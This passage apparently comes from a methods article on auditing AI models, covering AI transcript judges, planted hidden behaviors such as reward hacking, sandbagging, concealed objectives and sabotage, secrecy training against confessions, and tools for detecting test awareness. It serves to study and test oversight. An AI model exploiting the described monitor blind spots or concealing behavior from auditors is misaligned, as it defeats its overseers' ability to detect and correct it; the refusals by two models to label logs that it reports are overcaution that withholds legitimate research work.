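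Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also warned that their own impressions probably reflected the agents' biases, because they had often read only an agent's summary of a transcript.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators asked a second agent to review the case, and it said the first may have made the behavior sound too concerning, since the other agents involved had approved it. Both reviewers ran on the same model, so they shared the same slant. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them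 out.

They used several safeguards:

- They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one type of behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Another agent then read the top-rated passages together with a random selection.
- The investigators read many of the selected passages themselves, as well as some random ones.
- To find out whether transcripts were missing, an agent took 100 random messages from the incident and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely sender for six more.
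- To check their estimates of when things happened, they hid known times and estimated them again, with a typical error of 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions.

The checks on missing transcripts and on times are the most convincing, because each had a known right answer. The agents' interpretations had no such answer to check against. The search results also depended heavily on wording. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown interest in a certain kind of misconduct, but earlier versions with looser criteria had given about 50%. An early search for deception missed a category that a dedicated search later found.

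METR concluded that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read so much in six days, so the alternative was a much smaller investigation.

### What human labels can settle

Transcripts that people have already labeled allow a more direct test of AI readers. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, a METR collection of AI agent logs, some of which human reviewers had labeled for misbehavior. They then compared the models' verdicts with the labels.

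A judge can catch more misbehavior by flagging more transcripts, so judges should be compared at the same false alarm rate. When the judges flagged 5% of the clean transcripts, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson consider this good enough for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for work that has to catch almost every case.

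Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to comply, but they kept METR's wording so the results stayed comparable. Refusals can bias an audit if the auditor drops them without saying so. In Slater and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditing agent, a safety filter blocked it unless it had the codebase, so the remaining audits could not be compared fairly. An auditor should count refusals separately and never treat them as clean results.

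The 80% figure is based mostly on sandbagging cases in which researchers told a model to fail, then edited the instruction out of its written reasoning. The figure may not apply to models that sandbag on their own initiative, since they may leave different signs. Setting the threshold for the 5% rate also requires transcripts known to be clean, and the same threshold could produce far more false alarms on a new kind of task.

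Human labels mainly show whether a judge applies the rubric as people would. Lim and Neo had a person check 30 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts or the target's name. The person agreed with the judge on all 18 decidable cases about credentials and read-only files, but on only 7 of 10 about question-only conversations. In the other three, the target had edited only comments or documentation. The rubric counted any edit, but the person ignored edits that didn't affect the program. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts, which is reasonable if their report makes the definition clear. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the flagged conversations would have counted.

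The choice of transcripts also limits what labels can show. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 65 hand-labeled transcripts to check their judges' verdicts on whether a target had mentioned being tested. At least one judge had flagged each transcript, so the sample could reveal false alarms but not cases that every judge had missed. Human readers also see the same transcript as the judge, so if the target never had an opportunity to misbehave, or suspected a test without writing it down, more careful reading won't reveal how it would have behaved otherwise.

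### Checks before reporting a finding

The judge should also score some control transcripts, with nothing to mark them as controls. Some can be real sessions that no agent has touched. Lim and Neo searched for signs that the target suspected a test and found possible ones in 5 of 900 audits and 1 of 100 real sessions, so these signs were no more common in the audits than in ordinary use. Other controls can keep the scenario but remove the temptation, for example by making a read-only file editable. Any misconduct the judge reports there is a false alarm. Gautam and colleagues also compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. With their more reliable agents and judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored as safer than one of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. That is good evidence that the tool can detect missing refusals,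 but it may still miss a subtler problem.

The auditor should use at least two auditing agents and two judges, preferably from different companies, and run every combination on the same seeds. The report should give the result for each combination, because an average can hide a combination that reverses the result. Repeated runs show how much of any difference is due to chance. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, which used a 100-point scale, a single run on a safe target was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points of it.

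Someone also has to count how often the target had an opportunity to misbehave. Suppose a target finds credentials in 20 of 100 audits and misuses them in 4. Its misuse rate is 4% per audit and 20% per opportunity. The report should include both rates, because a target that searches more widely will find more credentials, and how widely it searches is also part of its behavior.

Finally, people should read a random sample of the transcripts, including ones the judge did not flag. They should not know the judge's verdict or which model is the target, and they should be allowed to answer "can't tell". The unflagged sample has to be large enough to reveal misses. Lim and Neo's check found none, but it included only three clearly unflagged transcripts for each judge. Even if a judge had missed the behavior in half of all unflagged transcripts, a random sample of three would contain no misses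 one time in eight. If a random sample of 60 contains none, the judge probably missed the behavior in fewer than 5% of unflagged transcripts. The readers should also check the auditing agent's messages and note where it suggested the misconduct, kept pressing after a refusal or failed to create the situation the seed described.

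## Calibrating tools on models with planted behaviors

Swapping the target or changing the tool shows whether a report depends on the target, but not how often such reports are right. To measure that, an auditor needs targets with planted behaviors, so that the reports can be checked against what someone already knows is there. Researchers usually fine-tune a model until it shows the behavior, then give it to auditors who don't know what to look for.

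The auditor can then measure two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of planted targets in which the tool reports the behavior, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean targets in which it reports the behavior. A tool that reports a hidden loyalty in 40 of 50 planted targets is worthless if it also reports one in 40 of 50 clean targets, and an auditor who tests only planted targets would miss this.

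A clean target should go through the same fine-tuning as the planted ones, minus the behavior. Otherwise the tool may be responding to something else the fine-tuning changed, such as the model's name or style. The auditor also needs a fair number of clean targets. If a tool raises no false alarms on 20 of them, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

Clean inputs can serve the same purpose when the question is about single conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor and counted the evaluations with rates above 5%. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so only evaluations with much higher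 rates are clearly distinguishable from noise.

### Fourteen behaviors in 56 targets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which gave 56 targets. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one target favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

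The researchers planted each behavior either with transcripts or with documents. For the transcript method, they trained the target on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behavior. For the document method, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had the behavior, then told the target it was PRISM-4.

Many targets then admitted the behavior when asked. In an earlier account of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained targets confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained targets on 9%. They therefore added a round of secrecy training. In the weaker version, they trained the target on answers from which a language model had removed the confession. In the stronger version, they also penalized the original confessions.

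An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times in each of 13 configurations. It could always chat with the target, and 12 of the configurations added a tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if a judge matched any of them to the planted behavior. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
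| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the target's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the tool returns all of the target's answers. None of the three uses activations. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

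These are only hit rates, because every target had a planted behavior and wrong predictions were not penalized. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviors and named ten at random would succeed in 71% of runs, more than any tool in the table. The real agent had to think of the hypotheses itself, which is much harder, but even a successful report could contain nine false predictions. An auditor who used the same setup on a real target would have ten predictions and no measured basis for believing any one of them. Auditors could partly fix this with the existing targets by counting, for example, how often the agent predicts flattery for a target with a different planted behavior. They would still need clean targets to find out what the agent predicts when no behavior has been planted.

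Some of the other nine predictions may also be true. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had, and planting a quirk can add others. In about 20% of the 11,060 transcripts they searched from their first set of targets, the target had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from targets with the stronger secrecy training. The training data had mistakenly included some user messages as model answers, which caused the behavior. An agent that correctly reported it would have been marked wrong because it wasn't in the answer key. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those targets and repeated the experiments.

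### How the planting method changed the results

The tool that has the target continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its gains on transcript-trained targets were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger secrecy training. This fits how the researchers planted the behavior, since a target trained on documents about its own quirk tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. A target that acquired its behavior in some other way may not have been trained on any such documents.

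The five tools that use the target's activations depended on the method too. They were two kinds of steering, a feature dictionary, an activation oracle and the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into word predictions. Compared with ordinary chat, their average effect was:

| Planted with | Secrecy training | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
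| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These tools would have appeared to help if the researchers had tested only the first kind of target. Part of their advantage on those targets may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the tools' settings using 12 of the 56 targets, all with the weaker secrecy training. On transcript-trained targets with the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

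### When the agent doesn't use what the tool finds

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge that knew the planted behavior decided whether each output pointed toward it. Several tools did well in such tests but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One tool let the agent have the target continue raw text, but the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two thirds of the runs, it never used the tool. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the helper version found reliably.

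Sometimes the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The feature dictionary returned entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this behavior directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

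A tool can also draw the agent away from things it would have found by itself. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered targets often admitted to misconduct that nobody had planted and the agent investigated those admissions.

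The gap comes partly from hindsight. A judge that knows the answer can recognize a hint about programming formats as relevant, while an agent sees it among hundreds of other entries. Such a judge's score therefore tends to overstate how useful the tool will be in an audit. The auditor should calibrate the tool together with the agent or person who will read its output, under the audit's limits on time and number of predictions. Where a tool did help, the effect could be large. For one target that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the dictionary, and 14 with the activation oracle.

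### A dictionary that may have worked as a search index

The tool's training data can also affect a calibration. The clearest case is an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in the reward models used to train chatbots. For instance, the documents said that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits.

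Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. The three that had the training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed after more than 70 hours of work. One researcher with a feature dictionary found the aim fastest, in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which dictionary entries became active. One of them led to the planted documents.

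This result may not reflect what the target model knew. Marks and colleagues ran an ordinary text search with the same sentence, comparing it with the training documents using a small, unrelated model instead of the target. A planted document came up as the 20th closest match, although only one document in 10,000 was planted. People interpret a dictionary entry by reading the training passages that activate it most, so a dictionary trained on the planted documents can work as an index to them.

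There is also evidence that the dictionary did more than this. The researchers found the relevant entries by giving it a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, while text search usually failed in this case. Two of these entries were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in generic conversations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a later result from *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Agents could win the game with a dictionary trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on data without the planted documents. This fits the search-index explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the documents takes away both the passages that the index would return and the examples from which a dictionary could learn the feature. To separate the two explanations, an auditor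 could apply the dictionary trained on the target's data to the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If the same entries become active on the same conversations, they reflect the text and not the target's hidden aim.

### The same game with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a dictionary on generic text without the planted documents. None of the agents had the training data. Agents with the NLA found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% without it. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks and found descriptions of that quirk as a known reward-model bias. The dictionary had entries for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

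This rules out a search index made from the NLA's training text but not a tool prior, because the NLA started from the target's own weights, and the target had been trained on the documents. The verbalizer might mention the Oxford study because its own weights contain it, much as the Qwen oracle could describe Tiananmen without any activations. Giving the verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would again test this, since the reward-model descriptions should disappear if they reflect what the target was computing.

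The researchers also used their knowledge of the planted behavior when designing the test. They read the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described specific quirks but did not mention reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar target would not know which layer to choose, so the 12% to 15% probably overstates how well this setup would do on such a target. The researchers also extended the grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rubric had given reports with such evidence too little credit. That correction was reasonable, but it could only help tools that read internals. To get an unbiased hit rate, an auditor should choose the layer, settings and rubric using one set of planted targets and measure the rate on another.

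Agents won less often when they had more data. Those that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. Those that also had the data from later training searched mostly there, apparently because they expected misbehavior to come from that stage. The NLA helped the agents that had both kinds of data, but it did nothing for those with only the pretraining text and may even have distracted them. The measured value of a tool therefore depended on what else the agent had and where it tended to look. This dependence would not show up in a calibration set where every behavior comes from the same stage of training.

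### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

Planting usually means training a finished model on thousands of examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can make the subject readable even when the target is processing something unrelated. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and at each of the first five tokens they computed

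δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

Although the text has nothing to do with the planted subject, the words that Patchscopes decoded from δ often named that subject. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty". Adding δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it answer a request for a joke with text about cake.

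The team tested this on 33 models with planted behaviors. An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. In the team's tests, ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

The probable cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed the δ direction, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text, as we would expect from overfitting.

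This weakens much of the evidence from planted targets. A verbalizer that names a secret word on neutral text may be picking up a constant signal that training the word in left in every activation. The signal comes from the target, so the tool passes the swap test. But a behavior that developed during broad training may leave no such signal, and the same tool could miss it.

### Whether dilution makes planted models realistic

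One response is to plant behaviors more realistically by mixing ordinary web text into the training documents. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that even one part in ten reduced the traces considerably, and that with equal parts the agents no longer identified the subject on average. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behavior. With this mixing, though, one of their three models learned the false facts less well, so part of the improvement in realism may come from a weaker behavior.

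In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often. Four tools that read activations still gave widely different results depending on the training method. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers used the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages. They were harder still to read when a new model had learned them from the answers of a model with the planted quirk. Apart from these two patterns, no method made quirks consistently easier or harder to read across quirks and tools.

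The models in that study were small (about a billion parameters), and the study tested the activation oracle only on prompts that did not trigger the quirk. A low score therefore means that the quirk leaves little trace when it is inactive. The oracle might still detect the quirk while the model is acting on it, which is when an auditor would most want to look.

More realistic models can be easier to read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that planting a behavior can damage a model. Some released models had learned a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions but could no longer explain their decisions. The researchers retrained 80 of them by *preference training*, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers, and most of the lost abilities returned. The models that recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. Across 19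 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These 19 models have only three quirks among them, so the training method could explain both how much knowledge they kept and how well the logit lens worked.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also advise against mixing in chat data as a matter of routine, because some of the mixed models became worse at conversation. They suggest averaging the planted model's weights with the original's:

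W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

A smaller q brings the model closer to the original but also weakens the behavior, so the auditor has to check that enough of it remains.

Dilution is therefore worth doing because it removes one known artifact. But it can't show that a planted model resembles a natural one, because nobody has a collection of natural hidden behaviors to compare it with. For now, it is better to plant each behavior in several ways and report the results separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

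### What carries over to a real target

A calibration measures the share of behaviors planted in a particular way that a given tool and agent find in a given kind of target. Applying that rate to a real target assumes that the target's behavior would be about as easy to find. Suppose a setup finds 80% of behaviors planted with documents and 20% of those planted with transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 10% for both, and that one real target in ten has such a behavior. If the setup reports a behavior, the probability that the target has it rises to 47% at the first hit rate, as in the earlier example of a hidden goal, but only to 18% at the second. If the setup reports nothing, the probability falls to 2% or 9%, respectively. The auditor doesn't know which hit rate applies, or whether either does, and should therefore give the whole range.

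The number of behaviors limits the evidence more than the number of runs does. AuditBench has 896 runs for each configuration but only 14 behaviors. A tool that always found seven and never found the other seven would score 50%, and more runs on the same targets wouldn't show how it would do on a fifteenth behavior. Bricken and colleagues report that one of their agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Even if those ten were a random sample of the behaviors that matter, which they weren't, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

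An auditing tool's failures on planted behaviors are more likely to carry over to other models than its successes. Anthropic ran a blind auditing game on three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. If an audit missed one of these models, there would be little reason to trust it when it found nothing in a model that does hide. Catching all three would be a necessary test for the audit to pass, but its hit rate on concealed sabotage would still be unknown.

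## Confirming a finding by intervening on the target

Auditors don't know the right answer for a real target, as they do for one with a planted behavior, but they can still test a finding by checking its predictions. If a tool reports that part of the prompt, or something in the activations, causes a behavior, changing it should change the behavior. The auditor can write down the expected change beforehand.

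*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites a well-known experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labeled "Texas" became active and the model answered Austin. When they suppressed that feature and added one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the labels had been wrong, there would have been little reason to expect Sacramento.

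The same approach works with prompts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so inputs of 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that they give 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. If the parameter names caused the mistake, neutral names should prevent it. When the researchers changed the names to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

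Evidence from an intervention depends less on the tool's prior than a description does. A verbalizer might mention parameter names only because its training makes that explanation likely, but intervening on the names lowers the error rate only if they affect Gemma's behavior.

### How CHIVE tests explanations

The Gemma example comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026. It looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary use, mostly real conversations with chatbots:

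1. The target answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the fixed question to every response.
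4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation cost about $2 in fees, excluding the cost of running the target. The researchers used only the measured effects and did not assume the written explanations were correct. They turned these effects into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these cutoffs is sensible because the difference between two rates near 50%, each from 30 responses, has a standard error of about 13 points.

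Models other than the target can still affect the result. The investigator chooses the edits, so causes it doesn't propose go untested. It also writes the edits, which often change more than intended. Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe each edit, without being shown the results, and flag those that changed several things. This removed about 10% of the claims. They also repeated the edits and kept the claims that held up, roughly 90%.

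The wording of the grading question can cause a less obvious error. The fixed question about Gemma's mistake mentioned "max" by name, so a grader that applied it literally might answer "no" once that name was gone, even if the mistake remained. This is unlikely, because the grader still found the mistake in about 57% of responses after another edit renamed the parameters "upper" and "lower". An auditor should read some responses from before and after the edit to check for this kind of error.

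### Comparing the tools with the transcript alone

The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effect of an edit. A predictor model received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. These predictors could read the target's activations but not change them or the prompt, because changing either would have come close to running the experiment.

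The scores below are AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls did not help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings.

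The predictors used the tools. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were toward "the edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools' outputs rarely connect cause and effect. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both. A judge found an NLA description that explicitly linked the two for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001.

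In one case the NLA misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user hadn't named, and it chose "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. But Gemma had copied the default, and changing it stopped the behavior.

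Tools may add more when the transcript doesn't settle the question. Denamganaï argues that this is the only case in which a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to this with a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning. When they kept only the claims on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, but the tools still did not help.

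Written reasoning can be misleading. The same model always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from first to last on the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Why real audits may differ

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviors, where an auditor can look for traces that the narrow training left and the prompt doesn't explain. In CHIVE, the cause of a behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

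In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why their result may not carry over to the audits Anthropic publishes with its models. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. The published audits also tend to focus on cases where a tool's output was unusually specific or surprising. They often make claims about what the model believed, which can matter even if nobody knows whether the belief caused the behavior.

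Claims about how a model regarded its actions often imply a prediction about its behavior. For example, the finding that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on learned tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also note that most published case studies don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

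This comparison matters even for tools that auditors use only to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors that NLAs had helped explain, left out the explanations, and asked two Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the NLA results came out. For every behavior, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions and may have included hints by accident. Even so, an auditor should ask a model for guesses before using the tool, so the report can show what the tool added.

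### Does the target suspect a test?

Some findings can't be settled by a simple edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so they varied conditions that should raise or lower it and checked whether the NLA's output changed to match.

For each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random tokens of the target's responses and had the NLA describe each one. A grader then looked for references to being tested, and a single one was enough to flag the transcript. The researchers tried three kinds of change:

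- **Evaluations and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real coding sessions and other user traffic. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of these the target never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** They computed the difference between the target's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the activations raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
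- **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The 5% threshold is based on the 2 of 50 coding sessions that the NLA flagged. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 0.5% to 14%, which includes the threshold.

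Suppose each evaluation also had 50 transcripts, so that three flags would put it above 5%. About 5 of the 16 evaluations would exceed that threshold by chance if the true false alarm rate were 4%, and about 14 would if it were 10%. Finding 10 evaluations above 5% is therefore weak evidence by itself. A single evaluation would need at least 10 flags, or 20%, to differ significantly from the coding sessions by a standard exact test.

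Some of the results are stronger than the threshold suggests. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the NLA flagged 26% of transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench but under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The floor may also depend on the kind of transcript, since the rate was 4% for coding sessions and under 1% for conversations. An auditor should collect several hundred controls that resemble the evaluation. With 20 flags in 500, the interval would shrink to about 2.5% to 6%.

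The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If flags were independent, checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise a 4% floor to almost 8%. In an evaluation where the target could resort to blackmail, the target mentioned a test more often than the NLA flagged one, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near the remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the measure as directional. A higher rate suggests more suspicion, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the target suspects a test 20% of the time.

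### What else could have changed

The three results are consistent with the target suspecting a test, but also with simpler explanations. Šekrst and Geld point out that a signal for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would rise and fall in the same way. The NLA may also have responded to the topic, since the two flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations.

Another weakness of the steering test is that the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. So the result shows that the NLA can detect a direction associated with statements about testing, but not that the target normally uses this direction to represent a suspicion.

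In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a simple experiment separates format from purpose. Devbunova trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, as earlier studies had done. She then rewrote user messages as exam questions and added lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary chat. A second classifier trained on all four kinds of text. These are the shares that each classifier labeled as evaluations:

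| Text | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Line from a dialogue test in chat format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User message rewritten in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User message in chat format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual classifier had learned to recognize the exam format. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without that format had almost no effect. The second classifier did much better, but its training and test examples came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources.

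Devbunova did not test an NLA, which could behave differently. But the chemistry rewrite changed both the format and the apparent purpose, so it can't show which one the NLA responded to. An auditor can distinguish them by also putting real user questions into exam format. If the NLA flags those as often as it flags benchmark questions, the finding should be about format.

### Steering with an edited description

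An NLA also lets the auditor change the target's activations by editing text. The auditor changes a few words in a description and has the reconstructor, AR, turn both versions back into activations. The difference between them is the steering vector:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

The auditor then adds Δ to the target's activation h at one token, scaled to a chosen strength α:

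h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 a line ending in "grab it", and the model usually ended the couplet with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, choosing each about equally often. Some of the endings were garbled.

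This shows that the vector affects the rhyme, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. The vector would then work even if the target had never planned to write "rabbit".

The second test avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers edited descriptions at the end of the formula to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Steering with this edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

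The evidence is stronger because the edit changed only the reward and did not ask for an odd number. The vector can explain the result only if it affects something the target uses when choosing its answer. But the behavior depended on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

### An effect does not prove the description

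Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the NLA captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the target may respond to it as it would to a new instruction. A representation of the task, or a tendency toward certain answers, could produce the same result. A simpler possibility is that the vector just weakened the formula's influence, since the target gives odd numbers when there is no formula. A random vector does not test for this, but an edit that deletes the reward from the description would.

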